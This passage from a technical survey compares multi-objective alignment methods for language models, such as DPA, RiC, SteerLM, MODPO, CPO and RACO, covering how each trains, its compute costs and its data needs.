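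RiC can't make this distinction because it turns a weight of zero into a request for the lowest score. If the two objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, a user who wants only to prioritise helpfulness ends up asking for the most harmful answer. This setting produced the list of forged documents in RiC's bank-teller example. The rule also causes trouble with innocent prompts. Hardly any helpful answer about baking bread is also very harmful, so a request for both is probably infeasible, and a model that tries to lower harmlessness may give a worse answer.

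At (1, 0), DPA would rank answers by helpfulness alone. Being harmful would not itself raise an answer's reward, but the model could still be unsafe, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question can also be the most harmful.

A developer could let a target-based method handle indifference to an attribute by randomly leaving out some scores during training. A missing score would then mean that any value is acceptable, as in the earlier four-response example, where the policy saw only one of the two scores. None of RiC's published experiments does this.

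Giving an attribute zero weight doesn't keep it at an average level, though. Wang and colleagues note that helpfulness and verbosity are positively correlated, so training a model for helpfulness alone tends to make its answers longer. In the table, the direction (1, 0) selects the most verbose summary even though it doesn't reward verbosity.

### Compromises that no direction selects

Since $v \cdot r$ is a weighted sum, DPA has the same limitation as preference weights, which could never select the three-sentence summary in the opening example. Suppose a model can write a speech as a string of jokes, scored (10, 0) for humour and information, as a dry lecture scored (0, 10), or as a mixed speech scored (4, 4). Under any preference weights, either the jokes or the lecture get at least 5, while the mixed speech gets 4. A direction with two negative entries could select the mixed speech, but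 only as the least bad option for someone who wants neither humour nor information.

A target of (4, 4) would select it directly, and so would some other ways of combining scores. Tchebycheff scalarization, which *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) contrasts with the weighted sum, judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point $z$. One then picks the response with the smallest value of

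$$\max_i\; w_i\,(z_i - r_i).$$

With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, the jokes and the lecture each have a shortfall of 5. The mixed speech has a shortfall of 3, so it is selected. The $\epsilon$-constraint method, which *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* lists among the alternatives, instead sets a minimum for one score and maximizes the other. Choosing the funniest speech that scores at least 4 for information also selects the mixed speech.

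These alternatives need additional settings, such as an ideal point or a minimum score. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization the most robust on resource-allocation problems whose front was far from convex. However, the ideal point had to be estimated during training. This might be easier in DPA, which uses $v \cdot r$ only to rank sampled responses. Wang and colleagues didn't try it, but a developer could use the best value of each score among a prompt's samples as the ideal point and leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

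As with the summaries, the blind spot doesn't show up in average scores, because a policy that alternates between jokes and lectures averages (5, 5). Mixing any two policies can give average scores anywhere on the straight line between theirs, so the averages that all possible policies can reach form a convex set. Every point on the front of a convex set has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights, although several points may tie. Linear scalarization is therefore unlikely to look bad on a plot of average scores, provided the network can represent these policies and training can find them.

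Training may not find the policy with the highest weighted sum. In a language-model test with several objectives, including verbosity, *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) found that two earlier algorithms with linear scalarization responded to different preferences in a highly irregular way. The paper attributes this to the non-convexity of training a network with billions of parameters. This problem is separate from whether the policy with the highest weighted sum is the compromise the user wants.

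How often an individual reader misses a good compromise depends on the attributes. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimizes the software around AI agents, notes that the advantage of Tchebycheff scalarization matters only if the objectives trade off, and on one of its benchmarks a single candidate was best on both objectives. For helpfulness and verbosity, a model can usually write answers of any length in between, and each additional sentence probably helps less than the one before. The front should therefore bulge outwards, so that directions can select most of the compromises on it. This is less certain for pairs like humour and information, where a mixture can be worse than either extreme.

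Weighted sums of rewards remain common. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most studies still reduce several rewards to a single number, though the methods it lists for this include Tchebycheff variants, which are not weighted sums.

### How DPA trains the model

DPA needs a reward model that scores every attribute. Wang and colleagues added a linear output layer to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it by regression on HelpSteer, which has human ratings, and UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 ratings of four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They kept a next-token prediction loss during training because it made the scores more accurate. The reward model has ten outputs, five for each dataset's attributes, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

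Directional Preference Alignment derives only two objectives from these ten outputs, helpfulness and verbosity. Helpfulness is the average of UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Verbosity comes from HelpSteer because UltraFeedback has no verbosity rating.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the policy by sampling several responses, keeping the one with the highest reward and running SFT on it. Wang and colleagues class this as a form of RLHF, although it uses no policy gradient. A plain SFT model can't follow a direction, so they needed a starting model that could already vary its answers. They trained a SteerLM model on half of the UltraFeedback prompts and used it to generate 80 responses to each prompt in the other half, with many different target scores.

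So the first round of DPA depends on the kind of request that Wang and colleagues criticise. This does little harm here because, even if a target is infeasible, the SteerLM model still writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the selection step ignores the original target.

From the second round on, the DPA model from the previous round generates the data:

1. For each prompt, the trainer draws five directions.
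2. The model writes 16 responses for each direction.
3. The reward model scores them, and the trainer keeps the response with the highest $v \cdot r$ for each direction and discards the other 15.
4. A fresh copy of the SFT model trains on the kept responses, with the direction in the system prompt, which is the instruction placed before the user's message.

The last step uses the reward-conditioned SFT loss, with the direction $v$ in place of the scores. In effect, one model trains on data filtered differently for each direction. This gives up one benefit of relabelling, since 15 of every 16 responses are not used for training.

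If the rewards for one prompt and direction are roughly normally distributed, the selected response, the best of 16, scores on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The model learns to write responses like these, and the next round selects the best of its improved samples.

Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. The rounds alternate between the two halves of the prompts, so the model that generates responses did not train on those prompts in the previous round and is less likely to repeat memorised answers. About 15% of each round's training data is original UltraFeedback responses, included to limit forgetting. Restarting each round from the SFT model prevents small parameter errors from building up, although errors in the generated text can still carry over.

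Wang and colleagues used only some of the directions the definition allows. They drew the angle uniformly between 0° and −45°. An angle of 0° gives (1, 0), which rewards only helpfulness, and −45° gives (0.71, −0.71), which rewards a one-point drop in verbosity as much as a one-point gain in helpfulness. They saw no need to reward verbosity, since answers get longer anyway when a model is optimized for helpfulness.

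The released model takes the direction as a written formula. Wang's model card multiplies each entry by 100, so an angle of −15° becomes a request to maximize 97 times helpfulness minus 26 times verbosity. The card's recommended helpfulness weights, 71 to 100, match the range of directions in training. Its sample answer at −15° summarizes Romeo and Juliet in just over 200 words, including the play's date and a remark about film adaptations. That is still far too long for the theatre-goer, who would need a steeper angle. The released model may differ from the one in the experiments, because the card lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the starting point, which is not the SFT model in the paper.

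### Results on Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues compared DPA with three other versions of Mistral-7B. One was the SFT model that DPA started from. The other two were trained from that SFT model on UltraFeedback: Zephyr-β, which other researchers had trained with DPO, and a SteerLM model.

The first test used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts from outside the training set and ten DPA directions between 0° and −45°. For each direction, Wang and colleagues averaged the reward model's helpfulness and verbosity scores. The SFT model and Zephyr-β cannot adjust the trade-off, so each is a single point on the plot. DPA's curve dominated the SFT model, Zephyr-β and SteerLM from the first round on, and each later round's curve dominated the earlier ones.

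This shows that the model follows the direction on average, and that repeated selection improves the whole curve rather than only one end. It is weaker evidence that DPA produces better answers than DPO, because the reward model used to score the answers also selected DPA's training responses, while Zephyr-β, the DPO model, was never trained on its scores.

The comparison with SteerLM doesn't isolate the effect of infeasible targets, because the two methods also differ in other ways. For each of five verbosity scores, Wang and colleagues looked up the highest helpfulness score that occurred with it in UltraFeedback and requested that pair for every prompt. Such a pair is probably infeasible for most prompts, as the feasibility objection describes, because only the best answer in a large dataset reached it. But DPA also had 16 attempts per direction and up to four rounds of selection, and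 SteerLM had neither. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of selected data and also try SteerLM with targets that suit each prompt. RiC would have been a closer comparison because it trains on its own filtered responses, but it wasn't included, although Rui Yang and Shuang Qiu worked on both RiC and DPA.

The second test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers GPT-4-turbo wrote. After four rounds, DPA had a higher win rate than SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β, which it had clearly beaten under the reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo judge answers by different standards, and that fitting the reward model closely doesn't guarantee a high win rate under GPT-4-turbo.

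In a separate GPT-4 evaluation in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Zephyr-β had a win rate of 8.10%. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 8% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the benchmark can't reliably separate two models that differ by a point or two. The judge also favors longer answers, so a direction that produces shorter ones may lower the win rate even if users get exactly what they asked for. Wang and colleagues therefore report average length next to the win rate. Matching DPO while letting users control length would still be a useful result, since a DPO model offers only one trade-off.

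DPA also depends on the reward model throughout. Wang and colleagues warn that four rounds of selection can amplify the reward model's biases, and that if the reward model fails to detect harmful content, the policy may learn to produce it. Neither of their objectives measures harmlessness, so a harmful answer could score highly if it is truthful and follows instructions.

The experiments cover only two attributes and 45° of the 360° of possible directions. With two attributes, a single angle specifies the direction, so five directions per prompt sample that range quite densely. Each additional attribute adds another angle. At five values per angle, three attributes would take 25 directions and four would take 125, or 2,000 responses per prompt at 16 responses per direction. Fewer directions might be enough, since the model can learn from different directions on different prompts, but Wang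 and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test a pair like helpfulness and harmlessness, where users want more of both attributes but the two often conflict.

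## What "free of reinforcement learning" means and what it saves

Dong and colleagues present SteerLM as an alternative to RLHF, and Yang and colleagues stress that RiC needs only SFT. DPA uses the same kind of loss, yet Wang and colleagues call it RLHF. Much of this disagreement is about words, because "free of reinforcement learning" can mean four different things:

- **No policy gradient or critic.** An ordinary supervised loss trains the policy.
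- **No sampling.** The model writes no responses during training.
- **No reward model.** Training uses only people's ratings or preferences.
- **No reward maximization.** The objective doesn't favour responses with higher scores.

The table shows which of these ingredients each method uses, with PPO for comparison.

| Method and stage | Policy gradient or critic | Samples from the model | Reward model | Maximizes reward |
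|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SteerLM, first three steps | No | No | Usually | No |
| SteerLM, bootstrapping | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SteerLM 2.0 | Similar gradient, no critic | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| RiC, offline stage | No | No | Yes | No |
| RiC, online stage | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPA, first round | No | From a SteerLM model | Yes | Yes |
| DPA, later rounds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
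| DPO | No | No | No | Yes |

SteerLM's attribute prediction model serves as a reward model, but the method can also run on human ratings alone, as one step of its ablation did. DPO uses none of the first three ingredients but still maximizes reward, because its loss has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. Offline reward-conditioned SFT normally needs a reward model, but it only learns to produce responses that match the requested scores rather than to maximize reward.

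### Sampling, scoring and selecting

DPA's later rounds contain the whole reinforcement learning loop, in which the current model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the best ones more likely. Wang and colleagues describe their objective as a reinforcement learning objective. They chose rejection sampling over PPO for practical reasons of stability, memory and the number of samples needed.

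Even the update resembles a policy gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its reward. If the selected response $y^*$ gets a reward of 1 and the other 15 get 0, only one term remains:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, v) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, v).$$

An SFT step on $y^*$ follows exactly this gradient. But REINFORCE samples new responses after each update, while DPA trains a fresh copy of the SFT model on the same selected responses for two epochs.

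SteerLM 2.0 is even closer to reinforcement learning. It gives each of ten sampled responses a positive or negative coefficient, and the coefficients sum to zero, as they do in GRPO. Its target distribution, $p(a \mid x,y)\,p(y \mid x)$ up to a constant, is also the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 1$ and the reward $\log p(a \mid x, y)$. SteerLM 2.0 therefore approximates the policy that reinforcement learning would produce if the reward measured how well a response matched the requested labels.

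RiC's online stage also samples, scores, filters and updates, but relabelling changes the effect of the filter. The filter uses only scores, so if several responses to a prompt have the same scores, it keeps all of them or none. With unlimited data, filtering therefore wouldn't change what the model learns to write for any remaining combination of scores, only how often it trains on each one. In DPA, the prompt contains the direction instead of the attained scores, so selecting a better response changes what the model learns to write for that direction. RiC's online stage is closer to collecting better-placed data than to improving a policy, which may be why its filter added so little in the ablation.

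### How far selection moves the policy

Choosing the best of $n$ responses can move a policy only a limited distance, no matter which reward model scores them. To see why, we can rank every response the policy could write to a prompt from lowest to highest reward, breaking ties at random. A response's position $u$ in this ranking is the share of the policy's probability that lies below it.

For one random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses lies below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of the selected positions from the original ones is

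$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For the 16 responses in DPA, this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. It is an upper bound for the responses themselves, because many positions can belong to the same response. For example, if a policy always gives the same response, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

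Keeping only the top 16% of responses would move the policy about as far, since restricting a distribution to a fraction $q$ of its probability gives a divergence of $-\log q$. The same formula applies to an ideal reward-conditioned policy, so if one response in a hundred has the requested scores, requesting them moves the policy 4.6 nats from the data without any sampling. Offline conditioning can therefore move the policy further in one step than DPA's selection does, but it then has few examples to learn from.

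Repeated rounds add more than 1.84 nats each. If the model copied the distribution of selected responses perfectly, the best of 16 responses from the new policy would be equivalent to the best of 256 from the old one, and a third round would be equivalent to the best of 4,096. The bound for three rounds is 7.3 nats, and each further round adds almost $\log 16 \approx 2.77$.

Rejection sampling improves a policy in the sense that the best of 16 responses has at least as high an average reward as a random one. The next round starts from that better policy. Three rounds take 48 responses per prompt and direction, while a single round with the same effect would take 4,096.

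DPA's three later rounds probably achieve less than this, because the model sees only one selected response per prompt and direction, each round restarts from the SFT model, and some of the training data is original UltraFeedback responses. The bound covers only the selection, so errors in fine-tuning can move the policy in other ways. A limit on distance also doesn't stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

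### Tuning and stability

Training with a supervised loss removes many of the settings that PPO requires. For their PPO baseline, Yang and colleagues had to set a clipping range, a KL penalty, a target KL divergence, two parameters for estimating how much better each action was than expected, and the number of passes over each batch. RiC needs none of these, but it adds a filter threshold, the number of new responses and the number of online rounds.

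NVIDIA says that SteerLM gives reasonable results with limited tuning, but it is describing its own method. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates and five KL penalties for PPO, four learning rates and two KL penalties for DPO, and five learning rates for plain SFT. PPO needed the most tuning, but the supervised methods also needed some.

Once tuned, PPO worked at 70 billion parameters and roughly matched the original SteerLM on MT-Bench, but its TruthfulQA score fell below the SFT model's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy drifted because the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

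Supervised training can drift too, as Abadal Lloret and colleagues found when they repeatedly trained their version of SteerLM on its own outputs. A supervised loss makes each update simpler, but it doesn't guarantee that many rounds of sampling and training will stay stable.

Reinforcement learning may be harder when it optimizes several objectives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, argue that a weighted sum of conflicting rewards often worsens the instability of RLHF. They did not measure instability directly, but their results show how strongly objectives can conflict. On a dataset of safety-related prompts, their Mistral-7B SFT model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. PPO on helpfulness alone raised helpfulness to 9.52 and lowered harmlessness to −11.77.

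Li and colleagues keep PPO but compute a separate gradient for each objective, rescale the gradients so that no objective dominates because of its scale, and combine them into an update that should improve every objective. This raised the two scores to 7.48 and 7.92, so conflicting objectives alone are not a reason to abandon reinforcement learning. Computing several gradients takes extra memory, which they limit by using only the last layer's gradients to balance the objectives.

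### What the GPU hours include

RiC has the most detailed published comparison of compute use. For helpfulness and harmlessness, its offline stage took 54.0 GPU hours, or 103.6 with one online round and 153.2 with two. Rewarded soups took 622.7 hours, and PPO at five preference settings took 1,477.1. Two-round RiC used 10.4% of PPO's compute, which is where the advertised 10% comes from.

That percentage depends on the choice of five settings. PPO takes about 295 hours for a single setting, and two-round RiC takes about half that. Separating PPO from the SFT that precedes it gives a slightly better estimate. If rewarded soups consists of one SFT stage and two PPO runs, and the baseline consists of one SFT stage and five PPO runs, the two totals imply about 53 hours for SFT and 285 for each PPO run. The SFT estimate is plausible because RiC's offline stage has the same number of steps and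 took 54 hours.

| Alternative to two-round RiC | GPU hours | RiC's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| PPO at one setting, estimated | 338 | 45% |
| Rewarded soups for two rewards | 622.7 | 25% |
| PPO at five settings | 1,477.1 | 10% |
| PPO at eleven settings, estimated | 3,190 | 5% |

A developer who needs only one trade-off would save about half, and one who wants a fine grid of trade-offs would save far more. By the same estimate, a PPO run takes a little over five times the resources of an SFT run.

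Sampling takes much of the time even without PPO. Each online round of RiC added 49.6 hours, but its 4,000 training steps should take only about 11 hours at the offline stage's speed. Most of the remaining time probably went to generating and scoring 20,000 responses. Faster generation software would shorten these rounds, but it would also speed up PPO.

The comparison also holds constant the amount of training instead of the quality reached, so a shorter PPO run might have done nearly as well. All models used the same older GPUs (NVIDIA V100s) and the same memory-saving setup, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The ratios may differ with other hardware or full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used existing reward models, so a developer who has to train new ones would have extra work with either method.

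DPA's 60 GPU hours per round, or 240 for four rounds, are not directly comparable with RiC's figures because Wang and colleagues used newer A6000 GPUs and a different base model. They also describe the 60 hours as training time, which may not include generating responses. A later round could require up to 2.6 million responses, with 80 for each of about 32,000 prompts.

Some supervised methods sample many more responses than PPO. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, PPO sampled 8,192 responses (64 steps of 128 each), while SteerLM 2.0 used 400,000 over two rounds. Even full runs of all 25 combinations of PPO's learning rates and KL penalties would have taken only about 205,000. The published results don't include GPU hours, but PPO probably used less compute than SteerLM 2.0, even with its critic.

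### Conditioning inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train a single model to handle many trade-offs. Lee, Cho and Park's PPO method, for example, puts preference weights in the prompt and trains the model on rewards combined using those weights. This differs from relabelling because the prompt specifies the objective instead of describing an existing response. A response that doesn't suit the request gets a lower reward.

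In the risk-conditioned method from 2026, Liu and colleagues measured what this kind of conditioning costs. Their policy receives a risk level $\alpha$, and training maximizes the average KL-penalized reward among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its responses. A low $\alpha$ therefore asks for more caution. They compared three ways of giving the model this number:

| Policy | Training time | Peak GPU memory |
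|---|---|---|
| One fixed risk level | 1.00 | 13 GiB |
| Risk level in the prompt | 1.08 | 14 GiB |
| Risk level changes the attention parameters | 1.08 | 15 GiB |
| Risk level changes the final layer | 1.15 | 23 GiB |

Changing the parameters gave better control than writing the risk level in the prompt. With the attention version, one run replaced a separate run for each risk level, with little loss in quality. On a safety task, it scored 8.54 at $\alpha=0.2$, a level it hadn't trained on, against 8.58 for a policy trained for that level. The difference is well within the variation between runs. These results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, so the overhead may differ for larger models.

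If conditioning also added 8% to the GPU hours of Yang and colleagues' PPO runs, a single conditioned PPO model would take about 361 GPU hours, including SFT. Conditioning would then cut the GPU hours for five settings by a factor of about four, and replacing PPO with two-round RiC would cut them by a further factor of 2.4. More of RiC's tenfold saving would therefore come from training one model for every preference than from avoiding reinforcement learning.

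The estimate assumes that one conditioned PPO run can learn all the trade-offs in as many steps as an ordinary run needs to learn one. That may be optimistic for conflicting rewards, since Lee and colleagues found that a poor choice of training weights could make the Pareto front collapse. Yang and colleagues' comparison has no conditioned PPO baseline, which would have separated the two sources of savings directly.

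## DPO-based methods for several objectives and the data each route needs

DPO is a closer alternative to reward-conditioned SFT than PPO is, because it also trains with a supervised loss and, in its basic form, requires no sampling from the model during training. But it learns only a single trade-off between objectives. Some adaptations train a separate model for each trade-off, while others specify the desired trade-off in the prompt, as SteerLM and RiC do.

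### A margin for the other objectives

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, proposed multi-objective DPO (MODPO). It needs preference pairs for one objective, $k$, and reward models for all the others. Write $\Delta s$ for the difference in DPO's implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response, and $\Delta r_i$ for the difference in reward $i$. If a policy is optimal for the KL-penalized weighted sum of rewards, then for any two responses to the same prompt

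$$\Delta s = w_k\,\Delta r_k + \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\,\Delta r_i.$$

The reward models supply every term in the last sum. Solving for $\Delta r_k$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\Delta s - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\,\Delta r_i\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

The sum is the margin, which sets how far apart the policy should place the two responses because of the other objectives. The labels determine only the rest of the gap. With all the weight on objective $k$, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

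Suppose the pairs record helpfulness, the weights are equal, and the preferred response is 3 points less harmless than the rejected one. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $2(\Delta s + 1.5)$. At the start of training $\Delta s$ is zero, so the label already has a probability of 95% under the loss, and the pair has little effect on the policy. If another labeller chose the safer response, that label would have a probability of only 5% and would change the policy strongly.

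These opposing labels are essential because training on a single pair can only raise its winner relative to its loser, whatever the margin is. If the true difference in helpfulness is 1 point, the best $\Delta s$ is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$, which favours the safer response. The policy can learn this value because about 27% of labels on pairs like this one prefer the less helpful response. When each pair has only one label, the policy has to learn the value from similar pairs.

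The labels for different objectives can take different forms. For long-form question answering, Zhou and colleagues used data in which people chose the answer they preferred overall and separately marked errors in relevance, factuality and completeness. They took the preference pairs from the overall choices and computed the margins with reward models trained on the error labels. For their other task, safety, they used 10,000 examples from the BeaverTails dataset, which has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

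MODPO has the same optimum as PPO on weighted rewards but takes less compute per model. Training one language model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task and 9.4 on the question task, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for PPO. MODPO still needs a separate run for each set of weights, which meant six runs on the safety task. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* criticises MODPO for also needing separate reward models for different weights, but Zhou and colleagues train the reward models once and reuse them for every set of weights.

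A simpler option is to run DPO on both sets of pairs and weight the two losses. Zhou and colleagues use this as a baseline, called DPO loss weighting. It doesn't have the same optimum. For a prompt with only two possible responses, the weighted loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(\Delta s) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(\Delta r_i),$$

so it averages the probabilities of preference instead of the rewards. In the example above, this gives $\Delta s \approx -0.45$. If the more helpful response were 10 points less harmless instead of 3, MODPO's optimum would fall from −1 to −4.5, while that of the weighted loss would only fall to −0.55. Once nearly everybody agrees that a response is more harmful, the weighted loss hardly reacts to how much more harmful it is.

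### Putting the request into DPO's prompt

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, combined the two approaches. Their method, CPO, starts with reward-conditioned SFT on prompts that carry requests such as `Helpfulness:5`. A second stage then applies DPO with the same kind of request in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(c,x,y_w) - s_\theta(c,x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

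where $c$ is the request and the model from the first stage serves as the reference. The request also determines which response is $y_w$. A user can control some attributes and leave the others open, and a response with scores $p_1, \dots, p_m$ has the conditional value

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if attribute } i \text{ is controlled,}\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

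A controlled attribute lowers the value in proportion to its distance from the requested score, while an uncontrolled attribute contributes its full score. The $\omega_i$ weight the attributes, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much distance from the requested score matters. Guo and colleagues built their training pairs with equal $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i = 0.5$.

For example, response A might score 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, while response B scores 2 and 4. The table leaves out the equal $\omega_i$, which don't affect the order.

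| Request | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | A |
| Helpfulness 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 | −1.5 + 4 = 2.5 | A |
| Helpfulness 4 | −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 | −1 + 4 = 3 | B |
| Helpfulness 2 | −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 | 0 + 4 = 4 | B |

The preferred response changes when the requested helpfulness drops from 5 to 4. In ordinary DPO, the opposite labels from the student and the theatre-goer in the opening example cancel out because they share a prompt. Here the prompts differ, so the same two responses can be ranked in opposite orders, and the model can fit both rankings only by conditioning on the request.

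The third row also shows that a model trained on such pairs can miss a request even if it has learnt its training data perfectly. A misses the requested helpfulness of 4 by one point and B misses it by two, yet B wins because its honesty outweighs the difference. No permitted $\lambda_i$ would make A win, since the $\lambda_i$ sum to one. The trainer would have to give helpfulness more than twice honesty's weight.

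The second stage changes how the model handles attributes a user leaves open. In the earlier example with four responses, a model conditioned only on the first score favoured C, with scores (3,1), over D, with (3,3). CPO's conditional value is higher for D. However, this value is the same whether a response exceeds the request or falls short by the same amount, so CPO still follows poorly chosen requests.

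If a user controls every attribute and requests the maximum for each, $-\lambda_i(5 - p_i)$ differs from $\lambda_i p_i$ only by a constant, so the second stage amounts to ordinary DPO on a weighted sum of scores. *MetaAligner* (2024) includes a baseline called MODPO that is CPO's second stage with every request at its maximum. That baseline's results therefore don't show how well Zhou and colleagues' MODPO works or how well CPO follows different requests.

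### Relabelled pairs and online DPO

Relabelling also works directly on pairs. Suppose a reward model has scored A as (5,3) and B as (2,4), as above. The trainer can write (5,3) into the prompt and mark A as preferred, then replace it with (2,4) and mark B as preferred. This is CPO's conditional value with every attribute controlled and the requested scores taken from the two responses.

Each scored pair then gives two training examples. Reward-conditioned SFT on the same responses would make A more probable under (5,3) and B more probable under (2,4), but unlike DPO on the relabelled pairs, it has no term that explicitly penalises A under (2,4). Relabelling also improves how DPO treats good responses that narrowly lost. Ordinary DPO pushes down a response that scored 4 if its rival scored 5, even though most users would be happy with either. With relabelling, that response is preferred when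 the requested score is 4.

Like SFT on relabelled responses, this approach only covers scores that occur in the data. It also doesn't reward responses that exceed the requested scores, and it needs actual scores because "won" or "lost" alone can't serve as a target level in the prompt.

Online DPO creates new pairs during training. MO-ODPO, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, puts preference weights in the prompt instead of target scores. The model generates responses to this prompt, and reward models score them. The scores are combined using the same weights to pick the winner and loser for the DPO loss. One model learns all the trade-offs, and new samples can include compromises that a fixed dataset lacks.

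According to Lee and colleagues, MO-ODPO needs known bounds on each reward. It also needs a distribution for sampling the training weights. Its developers use a Dirichlet distribution, which can favor balanced or extreme weights, and they tune its concentration for each task to prevent mode collapse, where a model keeps producing nearly the same responses. Conditioned online DPO doesn't need PPO's critic, but unlike standard DPO, it needs reward models and has to generate text throughout training.

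### Conflicting gradients without a reward model

RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, needs no reward model. Each response pair has a winner and a loser for every objective, so each objective has its own DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ with gradient $g_i$. RACO corrects the update direction used by DPO loss weighting, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, because following it can worsen one objective while improving another.

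For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the objectives have equal weights, with $g_1 = (3,0)$ and $g_2 = (-1,1)$, so $g_0 = (1, 0.5)$. A small step against a direction $d$ lowers loss $i$ if the dot product $g_i \cdot d$ is positive. For $d = g_0$, the dot products are 3 and −0.5, so the step lowers the first loss but raises the second.

RACO searches within a distance of $c\lVert g_0\rVert$ from $g_0$ for the direction that most helps the objective that benefits least. At $c = 0.4$, this moves the update towards $g_2$, to about $(0.68, 0.82)$. The dot products become 2.05 and 0.13, so the first objective improves more slowly than before, but the second no longer gets worse.

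This correction comes from an earlier method for learning several tasks at once. With language models, it often moved too far towards the objective with the smaller weight, so RACO clips each objective's coefficient in the correction to at most its preference weight. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes them to 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio between the first and second objectives in the correction is then 60:40 instead of 30:70.

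The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions, any point the training converges to is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step could improve every loss at once. Any such point is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss. Conflict handling may therefore lead training to a better critical point, but it doesn't add new ones, and it doesn't fix the weighted loss's insensitivity to large differences. The guarantees apply to the DPO losses, which may not match the quality of the responses the model writes.

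For one task, the researchers used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries in which people had already labelled the better summary. For the second objective, conciseness, the shorter summary was labelled as better. The two labels differed on 60% of pairs. On any such pair, the gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions, so no update can improve both losses on it. Much of the possible joint improvement probably comes from the other 40%, where the summary people chose was also the shorter one.

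RACO fixes the preference weights for each training run, so like MODPO, it needs a new model for each trade-off. Its experiments used five settings.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods as their developers used them. Several could also work with other kinds of labels.

| Method | Labels | Use of poor responses | New samples from the model | To add an objective | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
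| SteerLM | Scores from a model trained on human ratings | Trains on them with low scores | Only for bootstrapping | Extend the attribute model, relabel, retrain | One |
| RiC | Scores from reward models | Trains on them with low scores | Only in the online stage | Get a reward model, relabel, retrain | One |
| DPA | Scores from a model trained on human and GPT-4 ratings | Discards most of them | Every round | Extend the reward model, sample more directions, retrain | One |
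| MODPO | Pairs for one objective, reward models for the rest | As rejected responses | None | Get a reward model, retrain at every setting | One per set of weights |
| CPO | Mostly GPT-4 scores, which it turns into pairs | With low scores, then as rejected responses | None | Score the responses, rebuild the pairs, repeat both stages | One |
| MO-ODPO | Scores from reward models | As rejected responses | Throughout training | Get a reward model, retrain | One |
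| RACO | Pairs for every objective | As rejected responses | None | Label the pairs again, retrain at every setting | One per set of weights |

CPO's first stage used 114,000 examples, of which 60,000 were general conversations from another dataset and had no preference scores. Its second stage used 120,000 pairs. That count isn't directly comparable to MODPO's 10,000, because each prompt in CPO's main sources has four responses, which can form up to six pairs, and the trainer can reorder those pairs for each new request without collecting new labels. Each MODPO example on the safety task needed its own two judgements.

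Adding an objective can also require new data. Guo and colleagues' main dataset, UltraFeedback, has GPT-4 ratings for helpfulness and honesty but not for safety, so they built another dataset, UltraSafety. They started from 1,000 harmful instructions, generated 2,000 more, and combined these with prompts designed to get around safety training. They then collected four responses to each instruction from a pool of 16 models, 12,000 responses in total, and had GPT-4 mark each one as harmful or harmless. They also added harmlessness data from HH-RLHF.

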